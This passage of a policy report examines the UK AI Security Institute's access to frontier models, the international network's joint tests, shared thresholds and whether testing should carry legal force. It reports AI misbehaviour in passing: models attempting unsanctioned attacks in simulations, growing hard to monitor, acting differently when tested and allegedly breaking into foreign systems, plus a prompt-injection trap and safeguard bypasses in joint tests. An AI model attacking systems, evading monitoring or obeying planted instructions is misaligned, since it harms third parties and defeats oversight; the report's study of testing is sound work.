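The administration reversed its decision within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and expected the British government to push for international regulation next.

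### Access that rests on consent

AISI turned out to need permission from both the developer and the developer's home government. The White House cited no law against sharing a model with Britain, and the companies could in principle have refused the White House. But they had learned from the June export controls how much a dispute with the administration could hurt them. AISI could not threaten them with anything comparable, and it had no court or agency to appeal to.

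AISI still had other ways to learn about the models. It also tests systems after their release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, so it could examine Opus 5.5 as a customer. But it would then get the same refusals as other customers, and any flaw it found would be in a model the public was already using.

An institute doesn't need permission to test models with public weights. But AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best of these were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. In February it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an institute that could test only open models would be testing systems that can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can.

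Gaps in access also damage research that compares one model with the next. AISI could report in December that models were becoming harder to monitor because it had tracked the same properties in successive models since May. If developers had withheld every new model that autumn, AISI would have noticed the change later or had to rely on the companies' own measurements.

Developers do have reasons to cooperate. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI presumably preferred to learn this from a government institute than from criminals. OpenAI's readiness to publish the finding also suggests that depending on a developer's consent does not always keep a tester's criticism from becoming public. In September, during the dispute, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Still, an institute has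 some reason to soften its criticism of a developer whose next model it wants to test, and outsiders cannot easily tell when this affects what it publishes.

In a post quoted by The Next Web, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. On 12 October, the day after the reported reversal, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

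A legal right of access would not have solved the whole problem either. The EU's AI Office has that right, but only for models on the European market. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organizations, so the Office might have had no right to access it.

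## What the network of institutes does and what it could do

An institute that cannot get access to a model before its release could still learn from another institute that has tested it. The two would need an agreement to share results and a way to tell whether their results are comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked mostly on comparability and has published little about sharing.

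### Ten members and a new name

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement of May 2024 that led to the Network but are not members in their own right. Kenya joined without having signed the statement.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the American government wanted the members to agree on priority areas of work at their first meeting. In October 2024, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the think tank CSIS, urged the members to settle their goals, working methods and relations with other international bodies. At the meeting a month later, the members chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance on testing, and the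 inclusion of countries at every stage of development.

The Network took its present name in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name suits the joint tests, but it fits some earlier work less well, such as a research agenda on managing the risks of AI-generated content. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Australia and Canada led the agenda, which the Network published in July 2025.

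### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. They ran the tests to improve their methods and did not use them to decide whether a model was safe to release.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ran models** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |
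| **Main models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents, and two open models for hacking |
| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading, exam questions | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and data leaks; hacking |
| **Languages** | 14, for the exam questions | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |

In the 2024 test, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team scored the model at 96.4 percent correct, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

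The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found two reasons their scores differed. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. About 83 of the answers to the benchmark's 1,319 problems went from wrong to right, although the model had not changed. Before the correction, a reader comparing the American and Singaporean results would have thought Singapore had tested a model that made almost three times as many mistakes.

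The reading test produced a larger gap, which no correction could close because no team had made a mistake. The American team wrote detailed instructions for the task, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The Singaporean and British teams gave it basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two reflected what it did with little help.

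For the 2025 language test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers judged 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. These results come from a single run in each language with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

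Institutes often use a second AI model to judge the answers, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In this test, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model advised the user to consult a lawyer but also explained what the test would need, and the judge accepted the answer.

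The 2025 test of agents was harder to score. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent.

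Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. A model also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not complete it, and in English about 30 percent of the innocent tasks failed for technical reasons. The AI judges did worse than in the language test, disagreeing with people on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task the user wanted to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent.

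Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office also varied the settings of a hacking test to see which mattered. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Success stopped rising before the agents had used one million tokens, but in April 2026 GPT-5.5 was still improving at AISI's much higher token limits. Institutes will have to repeat such tests for each generation of models, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no joint test published after July 2025.

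### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should, for example, decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. They should also report how uncertain a result is and review at least some of what the model did, even when money is short. NIST, the American standards agency, published the same list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which suggests that the United States was still taking part although it had missed the agent test.

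The members also listed five questions they could not yet answer:

- Does every test need a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they cannot do everything?
- Which methods and results should they keep secret?
- How much freedom should a standard report form leave?
- How should they test a whole product, with its filters and tools, as opposed to the model alone?

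Some members have since published partial answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes three of them. France's institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform, and running quick tests first to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute explains how to build realistic tests of whole products. Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as possible but withhold details such as dangerous biology questions and working jailbreaks.

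The first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July 2026. It guides private evaluators through an automated test, from defining the test's purpose to finding errors in the code. It recommends checking an AI judge against human reviewers on a sample of answers, a check that the language and agent tests had shown to be necessary. On the disagreement over the reading test, it says that evaluators should score all models by the same rules but may give each model different instructions to find out the best it can do.

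The document leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. AISI's examination of GPT-5.5 consisted largely of such work. The document also does not cover how to interpret results. It will help a company that wants to compare chatbots more than a government that has three weeks to decide whether a new model is dangerous. The members plan to cover agents next.

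### Is the coordination only nominal?

The Network's 2026 output is some evidence that it coordinates in more than name. Ten governments with different laws and languages agreed on a detailed method, parts of which they learned from their own mistakes in 2024 and 2025. An evaluator in Nairobi or Toronto can use the method today without asking permission.

The criticism is much stronger for the testing of new models. The Network has published no joint test of an unreleased model. AISI and the American institute both examined GPT-5.5, but through their own arrangements with OpenAI. In the dispute over British access in September 2026, one member's government was obstructing another member's institute, and the Network has published no rule for such a case. The Network is a fairly good working group on methods, but it does not yet coordinate what its members do when a new model arrives.

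### One model in five countries

The members could begin by dividing the work, as they did in the joint tests. Each institute checked the languages its staff spoke, and Singapore and Britain led different parts. The members have announced no such division for new models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that one institute could specialize in what happens inside a model while another studies whether models help people with dangerous biology. That would be more efficient than having every institute do a little of everything.

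Suppose a developer plans to release a model in Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Each country's institute has five weeks to test it, and there are five areas to cover: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control, and safeguards in languages other than English. The model has a dangerous flaw in one of these areas, and any institute that tests that area for a week has a 30 percent chance of finding it. These numbers are invented.

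An institute working alone that spends one week on each of five areas has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw. If each institute instead spends all five weeks on a different area, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent, and if they find it and share their results, every government learns of the flaw.

| Arrangement | Total weeks of testing | Chance that a given government learns of the flaw |
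|---|---|---|
| Five full tests, results private | 25 | 30% |
| One full test, results shared | 5 | 30% |
| Five full tests with different methods, results shared | 25 | 83% |
| One area per institute, results shared | 25 | 83% |

Sharing therefore lets the five governments either save four-fifths of the work or find far more with the same work. The third arrangement reaches 83 percent only if the institutes look in different places. Common methods make results easier to compare, but if all five institutes ran identical tests, they could all miss the same flaw, and the figure could fall back towards 30 percent.

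Dividing the areas has a different weakness. If the only institute testing for biological weapons cuts off the model's reasoning too early, as may have happened with Singapore's mathematics problems, four other governments will believe its reassuring result. That institute might also lose access, as AISI nearly did in September. A second institute should therefore repeat part of each test, so that somebody could notice a serious mistake. If this took one week per area out of the 25, the chance of discovery would hardly change, because testing would continue in every area.

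Developers would also gain, because, as Belfield points out, they do not want to provide access in many different ways or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. But a developer that lets AISI test a model may not have agreed to let AISI send the results to Kenya. The five governments would have to write that permission into their agreements with developers and decide in advance who tests what and by when, or they would spend the first of the five weeks negotiating.

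### Accepting another country's results

A government that relies on a foreign test has to treat the result much as if its own institute had produced it. The Network has no arrangement for this. Britain and Canada took a small step in October 2026, when they agreed to work on compatible standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Recognizing a company's security practices differs from recognizing a test, but both require governments to trust each other's judgement.

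Chemical regulators have solved a similar problem. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Inspectors from other countries visit each national programme to check that it enforces those rules. A manufacturer can therefore test a pesticide for toxicity once and submit the data in dozens of countries, though each country still decides whether to allow the pesticide.

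The institutes could copy much of this. They would have to agree on a short record to publish with every result, giving the exact version of the model, the instructions, the limits on tokens and attempts, and the scoring rules. In the 2024 test, the three teams could explain their different scores only because they had this information. The members have not settled how flexible a report form should be, but a short compulsory part followed by free text would probably satisfy most of them. Each institute would also have to let staff from the others inspect its work.

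Chemical test results transfer between countries more easily than AI test results, because a rat's liver reacts to a pesticide in much the same way in Canada and Japan, whereas a harmful answer in one country can be harmless in another. Canadian reviewers in the language test found that some prompts about breaking copyright did not work for them, because the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" had expired in Canada in 2016. A government could reasonably accept a foreign test of hacking ability and still insist on its own test of how a model answers in its own language.

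### Alerts and secrets

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish technicians detected the radiation two days later. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, passes on the information.

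Nothing comparable exists for AI. Companies report some incidents to the AI Office or to California, but the Network has announced no system for one of those authorities to warn the others. This matters because AI agents can easily act across borders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents allegedly took over a German website and broke into foreign government databases.

The members would have to agree on what triggers an alert, how quickly to send it and who receives it. A simple trigger would be a model gaining unauthorized access to a computer outside its developer's control. The trigger should not depend on how much damage the model did, since that often takes weeks to establish. The first alert could be a few lines naming the model and the kind of system it entered, with details to follow. The developer's home government might fear embarrassing an important industry, so whichever authority learns of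 the incident first should be required to send the alert.

Alerts about dangerous abilities are harder to share safely. If AISI found that a model could break into a common type of power station, other governments would want to know before the model's release, but an attacker who saw the warning would learn where to look. The need for such alerts is greatest for models with public weights, where the only defence is to fix the weakness in the power stations.

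A secret warning has to go through channels that the recipients trust. Britain and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Four of the Network's ten members belong to it. The other six, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, would need separate agreements on who may read a finding, how to store it and whether to pass it on.

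The members could avoid part of the problem by writing two versions of each sensitive result. The open version would state that a model has a certain ability and how confident the testers are, and the secret version would explain the method. This is close to the selective disclosure that Canada's institute recommends. Writing two versions would not help if a government kept even the existence of a result secret, as the United States might with its classified benchmark of hacking ability.

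### Two countries at a time

Members that want to cooperate more closely than the Network does have made bilateral agreements. Under a 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model and considered exchanging staff. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents leak private data while doing ordinary office work. The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada adds regular exchanges on new abilities and risks, but the two governments have so far promised only to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges.

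Two governments can agree faster than ten, and they can share secrets they would not show to the whole group. Bilateral agreements are therefore a useful supplement to the Network for sensitive findings, but they would be a poor substitute for it. Ten members would need 45 separate agreements to connect every pair, and a developer might face different conditions under each. Britain gains a good deal from Canada's researchers and intelligence links, but a country with no testers and no frontier developer would struggle to find partners because it has little to offer them.

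### Common thresholds

A test result can guide a government's response only if somebody has decided how much danger is too much. In Seoul, a group of nations set out to agree on common thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but developers still use their own thresholds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and could start a race to the bottom. It proposes a method for deriving common thresholds. For hacking and biological weapons, the method starts from the harm that people could be expected to do with the model, given how the developer releases it. For AI that does AI research, it uses the observed speed of AI progress, because nobody can estimate the harm directly.

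A simplified example shows why the form of release matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and that the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 to 3 in 100,000. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model then adds

1,000 × 0.00002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

If the developer sells the model only to vetted laboratories and just ten of those people get access, the figure falls to 2. A government with a threshold of 50 would object to the general release but not to the restricted release of the same model.

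All of these inputs are uncertain. Testers can try to measure how much a model helps, but they have to guess how many people would attempt an attack, and two careful teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The Network could narrow the gap by agreeing on which evidence to use for each input. Governments, not technicians, should decide whether 50 expected deaths are acceptable, because that is a political question.

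Governments would also need common test methods before common thresholds could work. If the 2024 reading test had used a threshold of 80, the American institute would have reported the model as above it, and the British and Singaporean institutes would have reported it as below. A developer could have chosen whichever result it preferred.

### Countries with little or no testing capacity

Most governments have no AI safety institute, although people in their countries use the same models. These governments can read the Network's guidance and use two free testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. To test models, they still need computing power, skilled staff, and access to the models.

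Kenya, the Network's only African member, shows how much membership helps. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's role in the three joint tests. Britain and Singapore led parts of every test and ran models in each. Kenya began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili. For the agent test, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, dangers familiar to Kenyans. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable.

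Like Kenya, Canada has no documented record of running models in these tests, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred to work on languages and analysis, and it could probably pay for its own tests if it wanted to. The published reports do not show whether Kenya had a choice. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

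Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The members would have to agree on who pays for the computing and for how long, and whether an institute may keep using the tools after the project ends. For countries outside the Network, a regional arrangement seems more realistic than dozens of new institutes. For instance, Kenya could test models in several East African languages and share the results with its neighbours, if richer members paid for the computing.

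Richer members have their own reason to pay, because weak safeguards in other languages can put them at risk too. In the language test, safeguards against jailbreaks were often weaker outside English, and an attacker in London can use a translation program to write a request in Kiswahili.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Belfield would go much further and develop the Network into an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The nuclear agency sets standards for safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would likewise set standards, check that companies and governments followed them, and spread the benefits of AI. It would start with shared tests and common standards, then use remote monitoring, and eventually inspect data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA also began small. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered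 only research reactors and small power reactors.

Critics object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous physical equipment, and expects that by 2030 a single training run could use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could find a site of that size. This reply holds for training but not for the trained model. A thief can copy the weights onto a few disks, and they can no longer be secured once a developer has published them. Belfield also concedes that the proposal would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers train powerful models with far less computing, which DeepSeek-V3 suggests may happen.

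The comparison with nuclear inspections is also weak because a model, unlike enriched uranium, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre had trained a declared model and still not know what the model can do.

The other weakness is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. Most frontier developers are in two of those five, the United States and China, so an AI agency with the same exemptions could inspect them only where those governments agreed. As an incentive, Belfield proposes that participating governments deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules. That could persuade countries that import chips, but it gives the United States little reason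 to admit inspectors, since American companies design most of those chips.

Belfield also discusses a milder proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify national regulatory systems, much as the United Nations aviation agency audits how countries oversee their airlines. This is a better next step for the Network. Its members could begin by reviewing one another's institutes, as the chemical inspectors do, without needing a treaty or access to data centres.

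### China's absence

China took part in the AI summits but is not a member of the Network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western institutes. The Network's members can test Chinese models with public weights, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But they get access to these models only when the public does, and they have no agreed way to warn the developers about what they find.

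The main argument for keeping China out is secrecy. A test that shows how to break into a power grid is useful to an intelligence service, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly for military reasons. American officials who hesitated to let AISI test new models first would be very unlikely to agree to share results with Beijing. Other members could also speak less openly if China joined.

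These objections apply more to some of the Network's work than to the rest. The guidance of July 2026 is public, so China's institutions can already use it, and a joint test of public models on public benchmarks would reveal few secrets. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. The Soviet Union helped to found the IAEA in 1957, during the Cold War, and China joined in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. Incident alerts would be a sensible first step because they require less trust than joint testing. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began hacking Chinese hospitals, both governments would want Beijing to learn quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

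## Whether institute tests should carry legal force

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before AISI could confirm that the model's revised safeguards worked. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. Governments that want such a duty could make their institute a regulator, or keep it as a tester and let a separate regulator act on its findings. They could also require developers to give testers access without having the testers pass or fail the model, or accept tests by approved foreign institutes.

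These arrangements differ most just before a release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, testers find that in three of ten attempts the model breaks into a type of control system that many water companies use. The developer replies that its filters will block such requests and that it will release the model on schedule.

### The tester as regulator

If the institute were a regulator, its staff could stop the release on 1 March. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give roughly this power to a new evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced model until it met the programme's criteria, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The department has weapons expertise because it runs the American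 nuclear weapons laboratories, but the bill would bypass the existing institute in the Commerce Department.

A regulator of this kind would have options between approval and a ban. Belfield suggests that it could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. In the example, it could allow the release once its own staff had failed to get past the filters. This would be quick, because nobody would have to explain the finding to another agency. However, the developer would have to persuade the same officials who had raised the concern, and they might be slow to admit a mistake, so the law would need to provide an appeal to someone else.

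The EU's AI Office is the closest existing case, but European law does not require approval before release. The Office could demand documents and examine the model, and the Commission could eventually restrict it, but the developer would not have to wait for either before releasing it on 15 March.

The Office is also a member of the Network, which can conflict with its role as a regulator. Suppose AISI had made the discovery under a voluntary agreement and wanted to warn the other institutes. The Office can investigate the developer, so the developer might forbid AISI to share its results with the Office. The Office could promise not to use such results against a company, but it would then have to ignore a danger it is supposed to act on. This conflict has probably mattered little so far, because the Network has published no joint test of an unreleased model.

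### A tester with a separate regulator

A separate regulator would receive the testers' report on 1 March, hear the developer's reply and ask the water companies how quickly they could repair their systems. It could weigh matters that testers know little about, such as how a delay would harm hospitals waiting for the model. But two agencies need more time than one, and the law would have to specify whether the release goes ahead if the regulator has not decided by 15 March.

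American transport safety works in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot ground aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration does that. When the board sends the transportation secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply within 90 days. The law also bars people from using the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so airlines have one less reason to treat the board's investigators as opponents. An AI law could copy both rules, but set the reply deadline in days instead of months.

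According to FedScoop (2024), a bipartisan Senate bill of 2024 would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department to work with the American institute. The office would have written a test for extreme risks, which developers would have run themselves. The institute would have provided technical help but would not have ruled on the results.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026, falls between this arrangement and the previous one. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that developers would have to share new models with the federal government before release. Schatz, Warner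 and a third Democrat tried to force a vote on the bill, but as of early October the Senate had not scheduled even a committee vote.

The board would sit in the same department as the existing institute and could use its testers. Building a second team would be wasteful, since so few people can do this work. Penalties would run up to $250,000 per violation per day. Six weeks at that rate would cost $10.5 million for one violation, while the hypothetical company in the earlier examples gained $460 million by releasing its model six weeks early. Fines of this size would not be enough without a power to stop the release.

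In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Under a bill that Anthropic has proposed, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

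### Access without a verdict

Warner had proposed a weaker bill in July. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer guidance that the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that developers would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing the model, and that the bill provides no way to settle disagreements about the results.

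In the example, the NSA would have had the model since 22 February. Even if it warned the developer on 1 March, the developer could still release the model two weeks later. The warning would still be of some use. The bill would let operators of critical infrastructure test the model against their own systems in a secure facility before its release, so the water companies could start repairs. The written warning could also count against the developer in court.

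The bill's penalties are easier to avoid. A developer that withheld its model would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but the attorney general would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A developer could apparently sell a model until officials noticed, withdraw it within the week and pay no fine. Withdrawing the model would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights.

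The American institute would not be the main tester under this bill either. NIST, which houses it, would keep a register of frontier models and host a board to determine which abilities are dangerous. The bill leaves developers to judge whether their models are covered, because the definition depends on what a model can do or "could be modified to" do.

### Accepting a foreign institute's test

A law could let a developer rely on a test by any institute on an approved list. If Singapore's institute had found the weakness in the water systems and Canadian law recognized its tests, Canada could act on 1 March without repeating the test. The law would have to specify whether a bad result from a foreign institute automatically stops a release in Canada or gives a Canadian official grounds to stop it.

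Recognizing only favourable results would be dangerous. In the previous section's example, each of five institutes had a 30 percent chance of finding a model's flaw. If the developer could approach all five and use any clean result, the chance that at least one would miss the flaw would be 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8 percent, assuming that they work independently. If instead a discovery by any institute counted everywhere, the chance of catching the flaw would be 83 percent. Developers should therefore have to register a test before it starts, as medical researchers in many countries must register clinical trials, so that they cannot hide unfavourable results.

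Aviation has used mutual recognition for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the certificates meet minimum international standards. Regulators also rely on one another's reviews of new designs. When the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, European regulators relied largely on the American review to accept the aircraft. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

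Europe grounded the 737 MAX a day before the United States did, and it reviewed the redesign itself before letting the aircraft fly again. It could do this because it had the legal power to stop relying on the FAA and still employed engineers who could check the FAA's work. A country that recognized foreign AI tests and closed its own institute would have the legal power to stop relying on those tests but would lack the staff to check them.

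Medicines regulators usually recognize only part of each other's work. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Since 2024, Britain has offered a fast route for medicines that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The British regulator can finish its review in as little as 60 days, but it can still refuse approval.

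For AI, a government would do better to accept a foreign institute's measurements as evidence and leave the decision on release to its own regulator. That would avoid most of the repeat testing and still let the regulator account for local differences, such as how many of the country's water companies use a vulnerable system.

### Would developers still cooperate?

A legal right of access would have put AISI in a much stronger position during the September dispute. Unlike a voluntary promise, it would also bind every developer that sold in the country.

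In voluntary testing, developers give testers help that a law can't easily require. A law can require developers to supply a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, like the one OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5, but it can't make an engineer suggest where the model is likely to be weak. If the release depended on the test, the developer's lawyers would probably check every answer before testers saw it.

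Aviation offers some evidence for this worry. NASA collects pilots' reports of near misses because many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which ran the scheme at first and could suspend their licences. But the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO have worked for decades alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Candour seems to depend more on what testers pass on to a regulator than on whether one exists.

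There is a case for keeping the tester separate from the regulator. The law could require testers to report dangerous findings but let them keep minor faults confidential if the developer fixes them. Developers would still be less open than they are with a purely voluntary institute, but that seems acceptable because an institute without access would learn even less.

The British government has preferred to keep AISI advisory. In an April 2026 answer, the minister Kanishka Narayan said its role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When an MP called voluntary commitments through the institute insufficient, a minister cited existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over chatbots, and the institute's international standing (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). None of these would stop the release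 in the example.

### False alarms, delays and lawsuits

An institute with the power to block releases will sometimes block safe models. Suppose it tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so more than half of the alarms will be false. These figures are invented, but false alarms will be common whenever most models are safe and the test is imperfect.

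The power may still be worthwhile. For the hypothetical company, a four-week delay would cost about $0.31 billion in sales. Delaying all 17 flagged models would cost about $5.2 billion, or $0.65 billion for each dangerous model caught. If releasing a dangerous model would do more harm than that on average, and four weeks are enough to fix the problem, the delays are worth their cost. The cost to society is lower than the company's lost sales, since some customers would buy from a rival.

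A second, independent test with the same accuracy would clear 8 of the 9 safe models. But it would also clear one or two of the 8 dangerous ones, so blocking only the models that failed both tests would allow more dangerous models to be released. A sensible rule would be a short automatic stop after the first failed test, during which a second team tries to reproduce the finding and tests the developer's fix. If the two teams disagreed, the regulator would have to decide. For the model in the example, this might delay the release from 15 March to early April.

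Developers would probably challenge longer stops in court. American judges can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and a developer's lawyers could point out that three institutes once gave the same model different scores on the same mathematics problems. The Network's guidance on methods would help a government defend itself, but it does not yet cover tests of agents, which are the most likely to lead to a ban. A short stop is easier to defend than a ban because the government only has to show a good reason to examine the model again.

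Deadlines protect developers from endless reviews, but they may also lead officials to approve products they would otherwise have examined longer. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the American drug regulator's deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though the regulator's staff disputed the data.

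Testing before release also misses dangers that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has said that such testing "is important, but it is not enough", and wants lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Medicines regulators use both testing and harm reports, and can withdraw a drug years after approving it.

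### Capture by companies and politicians

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, partly because Boeing had more people with the expertise. AI regulators face the same risk because they would supervise a handful of very rich developers that employ most of the experts. A tester who hoped to work for one of these developers might hesitate to block its model.

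An institute without powers depends on developers' goodwill. A legal right of access would end that dependence, but a power to block releases would give companies more reason to pressure the institute themselves. This is another argument for separating the two powers. Warner's July bill would seat experts from AI companies on its risk board but bar them from votes that would directly benefit their employers. According to King & Spalding, leading developers have gone further and proposed an industry-run body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would let them help write the standards they have to meet.

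Politicians can capture a tester too. In August 2026 Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If a statute let officials block releases under secret criteria, companies would have even more reason to seek their favour. Any such law should therefore require officials to give written reasons for their decisions and allow companies to appeal.

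Parliament or Congress must also be able to question the testers. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. Such a delay is tolerable for a research group but would be much worse for a body that could stop a company from selling its main product.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

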